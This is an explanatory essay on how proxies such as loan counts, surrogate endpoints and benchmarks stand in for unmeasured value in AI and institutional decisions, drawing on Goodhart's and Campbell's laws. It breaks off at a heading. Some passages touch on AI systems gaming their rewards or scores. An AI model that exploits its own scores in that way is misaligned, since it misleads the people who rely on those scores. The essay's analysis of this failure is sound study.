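# Proxies for Unmeasured Value in AI Decision-Making, and Their Limits

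## Proxies, and why some activities resist measurement

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they value but find hard to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives everyday examples in which people care about education, health and good research but measure test scores, step counts and citations. People used proxies long before computers, but AI systems can now act on them, dividing money, attention or working time according to whatever numbers they have. Much of what people value, including care, friendship and good judgement, produces little numerical data. Philosophers, economists and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether AI systems can use proxies to take such things into account in their decisions.

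Suppose a city library uses an AI scheduler to assign 100 staff hours. Some hours go to the lending desk, where a computer logs every loan. The rest go to helping visitors, such as showing a pensioner how to attach a file to an email or sitting with someone who can't make sense of a housing form. Nobody logs this help. The council wants a library that serves the city well, but the only figure it can give the scheduler is the number of loans. An instruction to raise that number doesn't protect the hours spent helping visitors.

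### What the proxy stands in for

The true value is what the council cares about, whether or not anyone can measure it. The loan count is the proxy. Help to visitors is an unmeasured feature because it affects the true value but is not part of the proxy.

We can talk about "true value" without knowing a formula for it. Neth, who works with a mathematical model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020, lets true value depend on any number of features of the world, including fairness and justice, and presumes that it is too complicated to write down. For one of his central arguments, he needs to assume only that some states of the world are better than others.

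Philosophers also separate two ways of being worth something. A thing has final value if people value it for its own sake, and instrumental value if they value it for what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions. Why is it good to help others? Because it meets their needs. Why is that good? Perhaps because it pleases them. Sooner or later the questions reach something that just is good. (The entry keeps the traditional word "intrinsic" for this. Christine Korsgaard argued in 1983 that "final" is the proper opposite of "instrumental", because "intrinsic" strictly describes value that a thing has through its own internal properties.)

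A proxy need not have either sort of value. The same entry considers a medical test result that shows a patient is in good health. The result is welcome, but it only indicates health and is not a means to it, so altering the result would not make anyone healthier. Many proxies work this way.

An AI system that learns what people want by watching them can easily confuse means with ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same either way, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the common methods of learning goals from human choices fail to distinguish between these motives.

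How much a flawed proxy matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely a system searches for options that score well on the proxy. A scheduler that compares thousands of possible rotas every night applies far more pressure than a head librarian who glances at the loan figures every few months, and it may find arrangements that no librarian would have considered. Neth sees particular reason for concern about AI because training often involves a lot of optimisation pressure, which will probably grow with computing power, and because a widely deployed system spreads the effects of a bad proxy much further than one person's choices could.

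Reliability and validity, two terms from psychological testing, help in judging a proxy. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The loan count is highly reliable, since two clerks who check the log will report the same total. It is also a valid measure of lending, but it has poor validity as a measure of how well the library serves the city, and counting more carefully won't help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how tests of AI systems go wrong, similarly notes that a test can reproduce its score every time while covering too little of its target.

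Agreement between human judges is a kind of reliability too, and it has the same weakness. In *JudgmentBench*, a study of how to grade legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that judges may agree because they all respond to the same surface cues.

Poor validity can be hard to spot from the numbers alone. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts research by Mullainathan and Obermeyer into which entries in a patient's medical record best predict a future stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors, though none of them makes sense as a risk factor. The model was largely picking out people who use health care a lot.

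### Three kinds of proxy

The loan count leaves out some of what matters, and Neth concentrates on proxies of this sort, which he calls subset proxies. If true value depends on *n* features of the world, a subset proxy depends on only *k* < *n* of them, usually those that are easy to measure.

A proxy can also include every feature but weight them wrongly. Suppose the library's true value is α*x* + β*y*, where *x* is the number of loans, *y* is the number of visitors helped, and α and β are how much each loan and each visitor helped matters. If nobody knows α and β, the council might use *x* + *y*. Both activities now count, but spending forty minutes helping a visitor with a housing form gets the same credit as scanning one paperback.

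With the third kind of proxy, someone cares about *x* but measures *y*, relying only on a correlation between the two. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this exactly and illustrates the definition with a traffic simulator. The designer wants short commutes but rewards the system for high average speed. Speed is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true goal across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. The base policy is some ordinary pattern of behaviour, in this case taken from a model of how people drive. The definition does not limit how poorly speed may track the goal in situations that the base policy never reaches.

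A number can be a different kind of proxy depending on what one takes the goal to be. If the council values both loans themselves and help to visitors, the loan count is a subset proxy. If the council wants people to read, the count is only correlated with the goal, because some people return books without opening them.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) offers a similar classification for machine learning, which includes measures that are sound where they apply but don't apply in enough places. For example, a city that can't afford to monitor speeds on every road might monitor only its highways, and so push congestion onto local streets.

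### Why people call an activity unmeasurable

The word "unmeasurable" covers several problems that need different remedies. The library's problem may be only that nobody wrote the help down, but often keeping records would not be enough.

Some activities are hard to measure because their results come late or spread widely. Basic research may take decades to produce benefits, often for people who have never heard of the laboratory. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) places long-horizon research on a frontier where work has value but lacks metrics and quick feedback. Prevention is also hard to measure, because success means that something does not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aspirin that stops a pain from starting. The pill does some good, but there is no good event to point to.

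These obstacles are practical. Researchers can follow large groups in a programme for years and compare them with similar groups outside it. This lets them estimate how many illnesses the programme prevented, even if they can never identify the people it protected. But a funding decision due this month can't wait for the results. Systems that learn by trial and error can't wait either, because they need a score soon after each attempt. This lends some support to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's concern, in *What failure looks like*, that machine learning will increase our ability to "get what we can measure", and so favour whatever is measurable.

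Legal briefs are hard to measure for a different reason. Experienced lawyers recognise a good one when they read it, but struggle to list in advance everything that makes it good. Yang and colleagues explain why the obvious proxy, who won the case, is misleading. A strong brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge leans the other way, and a weak one can win because the law plainly favours its side. Anyone can still record lawyers' judgements, without their reasons, by asking them which of two briefs is better. This obstacle therefore seems practical too, though it is unclear how much of what a lawyer noticed is captured by a one-word answer.

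Other things, such as intelligence, have no agreed unit. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their systems, with rulers and scales, because benchmarks indirectly measure abstract concepts that have no definite metric. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Where the developers defined what they were testing, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness".

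This obstacle can be practical or one of principle, depending on the case. People may not have settled on a definition yet, in which case agreeing on a convention would solve the problem. But they may also disagree about how much one part of a thing matters relative to another. If there is no fact about how many cheerful chats at the help desk equal one completed housing form, no instrument can measure the trade-off. Neth sets this problem aside and asks what goes wrong with proxies even if correct trade-offs exist.

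The worth of some activities depends on motive, or on nobody keeping score. Friendship is on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. A phone can count the messages and visits between two friends with perfect accuracy. But it counts a visit that someone makes to keep up a tally the same as any other, even though it is a different sort of visit. Kant held that a good will is good in itself and not because of what it accomplishes. If he was even partly right, a record of outcomes, however detailed, will miss some of what matters.

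Scoring can also damage play. Once an adult starts grading a children's game for creativity, the game begins to turn into an exercise. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries about a related problem he calls value capture, in which a simplified, usually numerical version of a value takes over someone's reasoning.

Friendship and play are the best candidates for activities that can't be measured even in principle, but this isn't settled. Evidence can suggest people's motives, even if it can't prove them. A stranger who quietly counted games from a window would probably spoil nothing. Measurement seems to do harm only when the players know about the count or someone acts on it.

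The practical obstacles to measurement, at least, are shrinking. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI expands what can be measured by turning previously unstructured events into data. A library could use software to transcribe every conversation at the help desk, sort the conversations by type and send each visitor a question a month later. This would capture much of what the loan count omits. But knowing that the conversation is being transcribed might also change how a librarian talks to a confused visitor.

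### Where a proxy enters an AI decision

Proxies can enter an AI system through training. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a score for each, called the reward, and shifts towards whatever scored well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes *r\**(*x*, *y*) for what the developers want from an output *y* in response to an input *x*, and *r̃*(*x*, *y*) for the reward they use. They build this reward from human ratings, labels from other AI models, or programs that check answers. The reward is misspecified whenever *r̃* does not rank outputs in the same order as *r\**. Their values can differ as long as the ranking is the same.

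This is difficult for complex tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a reward for a self-driving car would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and other things. Many of these are hard to measure, and the designer must also weigh them against one another.

A proxy can also enter after training, as the quantity that a working system is set to maximise. The library's loan count is one example, and watch time on YouTube is another. Google used the hours people spent watching as a proxy for how happy they were with what they found, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*.

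The last entry point is the test people use to choose between systems. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. Benchmarks help determine which changes to a model count as improvements, so whatever a test leaves out can also be missing from the systems developers build. Only 53.4% of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

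Some gaps in what benchmarks measure are subtle. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark that reuses questions from an exam taken without calculators, where the examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Other gaps are very large. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Well over half of the relevant coverage concerned models' tendency to make things up, and none concerned self-replication or evading human oversight.

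All three proxies could easily occur at the library. Suppose the scheduler's maker trained it on managers' ratings of sample rotas, the council told it to raise loans, and the city chose it over a rival because it predicted last year's lending more accurately. If a librarian then persuaded the council to add a visitor survey to the target, that would repair the second proxy but leave the other two in place.

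### Four positions

One view is that well-chosen proxies can represent unmeasured value in decisions well enough to be worth using, when people combine them and revise them as gaps appear. Neth argues that, under plausible conditions, maximising any fixed proxy will eventually lower true value, a result he calls proxy failure. Critics of measurement such as Nguyen hold that putting a number on what people value misses part of it, or changes it. Others would ask people for overall verdicts, reached without a fixed rule for weighing the parts, and have AI systems work from these holistic judgements.

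## The case that proxies can carry the value

Defenders of proxies often start with a modest definition of measurement. *'How to Measure Anything' by Douglas W. Hubbard* (2015), a review of a book the consultant first published in 2007, quotes his definition: "a quantitatively expressed reduction of uncertainty based on one or more observations". By that standard a measurement can be crude. Suppose the library's council thinks staff spend between 5% and 60% of their time helping visitors, and a few days of observation narrow the range to between 20% and 45%. The council would then have measured the help without logging any conversations.

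### Rough numbers and what they are worth

Hubbard argues that if people care about something, they must be able to detect it somehow, or they could never tell whether they had more or less of it. If they can tell that, they can put at least a rough number on the amount. So when a client calls something intangible, he asks what the client means by it and why it matters. *How to Measure Anything*, an online summary that shares the book's title, gives an example from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which was considering seven projects to improve "IT security". Nobody there had defined the phrase. Questioning showed that it meant fewer virus attacks, less unauthorised access and fewer disasters such as fires and floods. The department could estimate the costs of each of these problems.

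The summary also repeats Hubbard's example of a company that wants to know what share of their time its sales staff spend with customers. The company could add up 5,000 time sheets and get exactly 34%, but the error in that figure would be unknown, since people may fill in time sheets carelessly or to make themselves look good. Or it could check on randomly chosen staff at random moments. If 13 checks out of 100 find someone with a customer, the true share probably lies between 7.5% and 18.5% (a 90% confidence interval). Hubbard prefers the second answer because the company knows roughly how wrong it might be. The library could do the same at its help desk with a hundred random checks.

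He also calculates how much a measurement is worth. Suppose an advertising campaign will earn $40 million if it works and lose $5 million if it fails, and experts put the chance of failure at 40%. The company should run it, but faces an expected loss of 0.4 × $5 million = $2 million if the campaign fails. Knowing the outcome in advance would let the company avoid that loss, so it would be worth $2 million. A survey that only reduced the uncertainty would be worth less, and a measurement that couldn't change the decision would be worth nothing, however accurate.

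When Hubbard ran this calculation on about 20 IT investments, each with 40 to 80 uncertain quantities, he found that most of the quantities were not worth measuring and that clients had usually never measured the ones that were. One British insurer employed three or four people full-time to count "function points", a measure of software complexity, but their counts made estimates of a project's effort no more accurate than the managers' first guesses. If other organisations behave like Hubbard's clients, many proxies are bad because nobody chose them with a decision in mind, and people can fix that. For example, a library that has logged loans for ten years would probably learn more from its first day of watching the help desk than from another year of loan records.

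This evidence comes from Hubbard's own consulting practice. In *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (Analytics, 2014), he and Douglas Samuelson write that they have yet to find anything truly immeasurable. Their examples include the risk of a mine flooding, drought resilience in the Horn of Africa and the value of industry standards. People care about these largely for their consequences, which an analyst can look for. It is less clear that the argument extends to things that matter for their own sake. Someone can be sure that a friendship has cooled without being able to point to anything a stranger could record. Similarly, someone could count the hours librarians spend helping people and still not know how much those hours matter.

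### The price of leaving something out

The second argument for proxies, which addresses that last problem, is that people who allocate resources can't avoid putting some value on each use. The council may refuse to say how many loans a helped visitor is worth, but it still has to divide the 100 staff hours.

Suppose the council gives 60 hours to the lending desk and 40 to helping visitors. One more hour at the desk would produce 12 more loans, and one hour fewer would lose 13. If the council leaves the split where it is, it is acting as if an hour of help is worth between 12 and 13 loans. If it valued the hour at less than 12, it would move an hour to the desk, and if it valued the hour at more than 13, it would move an hour from the desk to helping visitors. If librarians help three visitors an hour, the council's decision implies that helping one visitor is worth roughly four loans, even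 though nobody on the council chose that figure.

An AI scheduler works from an explicit target. Let *L*(*h*) be the number of loans when *h* hours go to the desk, *V*(100 − *h*) the number of visitors helped in the remaining hours, and *p* the number of loans that one helped visitor is worth. A scheduler that took both into account would maximise

*L*(*h*) + *p* · *V*(100 − *h*).

Telling the scheduler to maximise *L*(*h*) alone is the same as setting *p* = 0. It will then keep moving hours to the desk as long as each one adds any loans, even when an hour that adds a single loan could have gone to helping three confused visitors. With *p* = 1, it would leave an hour with visitors whenever the desk could produce fewer than three loans. By the council's own standard, that value of *p* is too low, but it is closer than zero. Defenders of proxies don't have to find the right value to improve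 on leaving the activity out, but they do have to avoid setting it far too high. At 20 loans per visitor, the scheduler could leave the lending desk with no staff.

Help can count even when it is left out of the objective, because some visitors who get help will borrow a book on the way out and add to the loan count. The council could also reserve 30 hours for visitors and let the scheduler divide the rest. But that rule also implies a value for help, equal to the loans lost in the last reserved hour, which economists call a shadow price. It might be 20 loans during exam season and two in August, though a visitor's housing form matters as much at either time.

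But people's choices don't necessarily reveal what they value. The council may have inherited the 60–40 split from a predecessor. A father who works a shift instead of going to his daughter's concert may need the money for rent, so his choice doesn't show that he values the concert less than the wages. Philosophers who think some values are incommensurable, meaning they share no common scale, would say that an implied price is only a record of what somebody gave up. The scheduler will still apply some weight to each activity, however, and setting a weight to zero is also a choice.

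### Checking a proxy against the outcome

Medical statisticians have worked out in detail what conditions a proxy must meet. A trial may need years to show whether a drug helps patients live longer, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that can replace the late outcome. Lower blood pressure, for example, might stand in for fewer strokes.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a good surrogate, which is that the outcome must be independent of the treatment, given the surrogate. If *A* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the late outcome, then

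P(*Y* | *S*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

Once researchers know a patient's blood pressure, also knowing whether the patient took the drug should not improve their estimate of the patient's stroke risk.

The library could apply Prentice's condition to its help with housing forms. Suppose it offers an extra session to half the visitors at random, asks everyone a month later whether they have submitted the form, and wants to use the answers to predict who will still have a home in a year. The condition requires that, among visitors who gave the same answer, those who had the session and those who didn't are equally likely to still have a home. If those who had it are more likely to, the session must be helping in some way that the question doesn't measure, perhaps because the librarian also explained how to appeal.

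*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates two requirements within the condition. First, the treatment's whole effect on the late outcome must pass through the surrogate. Second, no hidden factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, well-organised visitors may be more likely to submit forms and also more likely to keep their homes. A library that ignored this would overestimate how much submitting a form helps. A treatment can even improve the surrogate while worsening the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. For instance, a change to a website might make people use it more this month but abandon it sooner.

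One early sign will rarely capture everything a treatment does. Susan Athey and her co-authors therefore combine several into a surrogate index, a prediction of the late outcome from all the early ones. The method takes four steps:

1. Find older records that contain both the early signs and the late outcome.
2. Use them to estimate how the outcome depends on the signs.
3. Run an experiment on the new treatment and record only the early signs.
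4. Predict each participant's late outcome from those signs, and compare the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for people who didn't.

Suppose old records show that submitting the form raises a visitor's chance of still having a home after a year by 20 percentage points, and that having a named contact at the housing office adds another 10. In the library's experiment, the extra session raises the share of visitors who submit the form from 40% to 70%, and the share with a contact from 20% to 50%. After a month, the library could estimate the benefit as 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 9 percentage points, or about nine more visitors in every hundred keeping their homes.

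*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this calculation. The groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Prentice's condition must hold for the early signs taken together. The relation between the signs and the outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the old records. If the housing office has changed its rules since those records were made, a submitted form may no longer be worth 20 points.

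The method can work well when researchers have suitable records. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with a company's actual revenue over 18 months. With more than a month of early data, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on the actual revenue. The study also tested using short-term revenue directly to decide whom to target, without converting it into a long-term prediction, and this did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing. The early data were useful only after the researchers had worked out how they related to the later outcome.

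Technology companies already use such predictions to make decisions. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the "overall evaluation criterion", a single metric, often based on surrogates, that a company uses to decide whether a product change succeeded. It also describes a shortcut in which a company treats the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as the long-run effect on the same metric.

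### The heart drugs that passed the wrong test

The standard example of a failed surrogate is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Patients who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors had reason to hope that they would save lives. According to the abstract in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, the trial randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs had already achieved the proxy in these patients.

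Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), as NEJM Journal Watch reports. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) puts one-year survival at 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs early.

The requirement that the drugs' whole effect pass through the surrogate almost certainly failed. If the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing extra beats, and fewer extra beats meant a lower risk, fewer treated patients should have died. More of them died, so the drugs must have been doing harm by some other route. The causes of death support this. Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm rose from 16 on placebo to 43 on the drugs, but deaths from shock after a new heart attack also rose, from 3 to 11. It is hard to see how a lack of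 extra beats could have caused the deaths from shock. According to the abstract, the mechanism remained unknown.

The other requirement may also have failed. Extra beats might be mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would not repair the damage. That would explain why the drugs did not help, though not why they killed people.

CAST is a warning about plausible proxies, but it also shows how people can catch a bad one. The investigators found the problem within a couple of years because they randomised patients and counted deaths. To validate a surrogate, someone must observe the true outcome in at least one group of people. A city can eventually find out who kept their home, but it can only ask visitors whether they felt less alone after an afternoon at the help desk.

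### Pricing unpaid care

When nobody has recorded an outcome, economists often put a price on the effort instead. Unpaid care is the best-known example. Gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out the hours people spend looking after their relatives, so a government that judged policies by their effect on GDP would see a gain whenever someone gave up caring for a parent to take a job.

Economists have two main ways to put a money value on unpaid care. Replacement cost is what a family would have to pay someone else to do the work, and opportunity cost is what the carer could have earned in the same time. Suppose a woman spends ten hours a week looking after her father. A home care worker charges $18 an hour, and she could earn $40 an hour in her profession. Her care is worth 10 × $18 = $180 a week by replacement cost and 10 × $40 = $400 a week by opportunity cost.

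The $220 gap has nothing to do with the care itself. If her brother, who earns $18 an hour, took over and did everything just as well, the opportunity cost would fall to $180 and their father would be no worse off. One method uses the going rate for a stranger and the other uses what the carer gives up, so neither measures what the father gets from having his daughter there. Both also value care by the hour, so a carer who takes twice as long over the same tasks appears to produce twice as much.

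The two figures can still guide some decisions. If a city can preserve those ten hours of care for $150, the spending is justified by either method. At $300 the answer depends on the method, and the city needs to think harder about what it is trying to value. Even at $500 the spending could be justified, because the care may be worth more than either figure. If the daughter could have worked those hours and chose to be with her father instead, we can infer that the time was worth at least $400 to her, but we can infer much less if she had no choice. Even so, a budgeting system that used $180 would record a loss when the care stopped, while a system with no figure for care would not.

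### Recent attempts to measure the unmeasured

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of research judgement, which is often thought to be unmeasurable. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it measures only the last two. Each of its eight tasks poses a problem in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. The person or AI model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carries it out. This repeats until they have used 40 hours of computing on one chip or 120 hours have passed. A hidden set of test data determines the final score.

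Jaffe and Sherburn then convert scores into efficiency. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model has twice the expert's taste. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the 20 models they tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

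They also checked whether the set-up had distorted the result. Letting one model both design and code its experiments made almost no difference (0.80 against 0.84 for Claude Opus 4.8). Hiding the scoring method mattered more. On four tasks where models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Real researchers usually work without a scoring function, so this significantly limits what the main figure can predict.

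The benchmark omits the choice of problem, which many scientists would consider the most important part of taste. Its headline figure can also miss differences in craft. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, but it also scored above the expert standard, though not clearly. The trend also depends heavily on the choice of proxy. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores in the same runs have doubled only every 14.6 months.

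*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to measuring the missing skill. It asks models which of two AI safety research proposals is better and scores them by how often they agree with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Models do worse than people here, but the standard also differs from that of *TasteVal*, which scores experiments by how they turn out.

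Researchers studying how AI affects its users have had to settle for evidence further from the outcome. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) contains 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Each describes something a chatbot might do, such as encouraging a user to reflect or using pet names. One AI model plays a teenager or an adult in a conversation of up to six turns, pushing the chatbot towards a mistake, and another model judges whether the behaviour occurred. Across 48,540 conversations, ten chatbots showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviours in only 16.3% of tests, often because they did students' work for them.

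The AI judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases that several experts had reviewed, but the experts often disagreed with one another. On the four metrics that allowed a comparison, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time. When the researchers asked whether the sample conversations properly tested the metrics, experts answered yes in 20 of 33 assessments and were unsure in ten. GPT-5.6 Luna's rank at avoiding harm also depended on the weighting, falling from second when every conversation counted equally to fourth when every benchmark did.

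Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they measure behavioural proxies, not outcomes. A chatbot that passes a test of supporting users' independence has not been shown to make anyone more independent. In surrogate index terms, they have collected early signs but have no records linking those signs to people's later lives. Other researchers could supply that link by following real users for a year or two. Until they do, a developer who optimises for the ImpactBench score is relying on the experts' theories about what is good for people.

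Musical creativity is harder still, because listeners disagree about the outcome itself. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) proposes measures for the three parts of creativity in the philosopher Margaret Boden's account: value, novelty and surprise. Its measure of surprise is the information content of a note or chord, −log P(*x*), where P(*x*) is its probability given the music so far. In base 2, a chord that a listener would expect half the time carries 1 bit, and one expected once in 32 times carries 5 bits. To measure novelty, the paper converts each piece into a list of numbers and calculates its distance from the music that the AI system trained on. For value, it suggests, among other things, estimating how strongly the music departs from emotional neutrality.

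A string of random notes would score very well on surprise, so much depends on the measure of value, which is the weakest of the three. Rossignol and colleagues concede that value "can hardly be quantified objectively". They have not yet compared any of their measures with listeners' judgements, and an earlier study they discuss gives some reason for doubt. When 43 listeners judged unfinished pieces, value and novelty were enough to predict how creative the listeners found the pieces, and surprise added nothing. Rossignol and colleagues also have no formula for combining the three scores. They suggest that a system could learn the weights from people's preferences, but note that this would bring back the subjectivity they had hoped to avoid.

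## Campbell's law: what happens when people are judged by a number

A librarian whose job depends on loan figures might scan a few extra books before closing to raise them, whereas a heart patient has no reason to fake a heartbeat. The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated this problem as a general law in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, reprinted as Campbell (2011). The more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

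Campbell described these as two laws, and either can hold without the other. The number may become inaccurate, or the work it describes may get worse. He illustrates both with police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves. Officers under pressure to raise the rate can wait to record a complaint until they have solved it. That makes the figure wrong, though the policing may be no worse. But Campbell also cites research by Jerome Skolnick, who found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, because each confession improved the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. If so, the police were closing cases they hadn't solved and rewarding burglars for lying.

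Campbell thought the pressure to corrupt a number came from using it, not from collecting it. Chicago took elaborate precautions to protect its elections and very few to protect its census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for much.

### Goodhart, Strathern and the question of priority

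The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about British monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. Suppose the amount of money in an economy has risen and fallen with prices for years. If the government restricts the money supply to hold prices down, banks and borrowers may change how they behave, and the old relationship may disappear.

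The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, about the auditing of British universities. She was adapting Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure.

Goodhart and Strathern described what happens to the measure. Campbell also claimed that the work itself suffers, which doesn't follow from their claims. If every hospital worked hard to shorten its waiting times, those times could become a poor guide to a hospital's overall quality, but patients might still be better off.

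Goodhart's paper appeared a year before Campbell's, but Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell came first, because he had been publishing versions of the idea since 1969. In *Reforms as experiments*, Campbell (1969) observed that most administrators prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control, which comes close to stating the later law. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, agrees that Campbell came first and says the two men noticed the problem independently.

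### Four ways a measure can fail

People now use "Goodhart's law" for several problems. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, only one of which requires anyone to game the measure.

The simplest is regressional. Suppose a city promotes whichever of its 50 help-desk librarians got the best visitor ratings last month. Each rating reflects skill plus luck, such as who happened to walk in. Choosing the highest rating therefore also tends to choose someone who was lucky. If skill and luck are independent and follow normal distributions, then

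expected skill = average + *r* × (rating − average),

where *r* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from skill. If skill and luck contribute equally, *r* is one half, and a librarian who scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better than average. Promoting her is still sensible, since nobody else has a higher expected skill. But the city will be disappointed if it expects next month's ratings to be as good. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

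Extremal failure happens when selection reaches conditions that nobody had observed when they chose the measure. For example, an engineer might learn how wind speed varies with height from tower readings. The pattern could be correct near the ground but mislead the engineer about sites above the atmospheric boundary layer, where the relationship changes. Even if the relationship stays the same everywhere, a straight line can fit a gentle curve well over a short range and be badly wrong further out.

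In causal failure, the person using a measure breaks its link with the goal by acting on the measure. Wind speed is a good guide to where to build a windmill, but a developer who crowds one windy valley with windmills will slow the wind there. This can happen even if the developer understood the original relationship perfectly. The heart drugs in CAST also seem to be an example, since they suppressed a warning sign without removing the danger.

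Adversarial failure requires a second party with different goals. In the usual example, a possibly untrue story about colonial India, officials offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Even without the offer of a reward, the second party can cause this kind of failure if they know which measure someone else will use and choose actions that will look good by it. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this category.

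So honest staff are only a partial protection. A city that replaced its managers with an AI scheduler would remove some people's motives for cheating, but it could still promote the lucky, rely on patterns outside the range where they hold, or break a useful correlation by acting on it. (AI systems can also learn to exploit their own scores.)

### What happened to test scores

Schools provide some of the clearest evidence on Campbell's law, because researchers can compare a test that matters to teachers with one that doesn't. In the early 1990s Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools according to their results on a new state test. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared those results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given only to a sample of pupils, with no consequences for their schools. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores rose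 by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but did not improve on the federal one. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to roughly the top quarter.

The two tests covered somewhat different material, so their scores didn't have to rise together. But if children had really become that much better at reading, both tests should have shown some improvement. The comparison is good evidence that the state's scores had become inflated. It is weaker evidence that education suffered, since a flat federal score means that reading stayed about the same. If there was any harm, it was more likely in whatever teachers dropped to make time for test practice.

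Some teachers went beyond test practice and cheated. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for signs that staff in Chicago's elementary schools had altered pupils' answers. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for suspicious runs of identical answers on different pupils' sheets. In 2003 they estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year, and found that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Their method would miss careful cheating, but outright fraud probably still explains much less score inflation than ordinary teaching to the test, which no one would need to hide.

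Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors gave extra lessons to struggling children and were paid more when a child's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. When challenged, they replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as higher scores on that test. They had a point about the contract, but most people thought their conduct was scandalous. Campbell thought that achievement tests may be good indicators under "normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that they lose their value once the scores become the goal.

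### English hospitals under "targets and terror"

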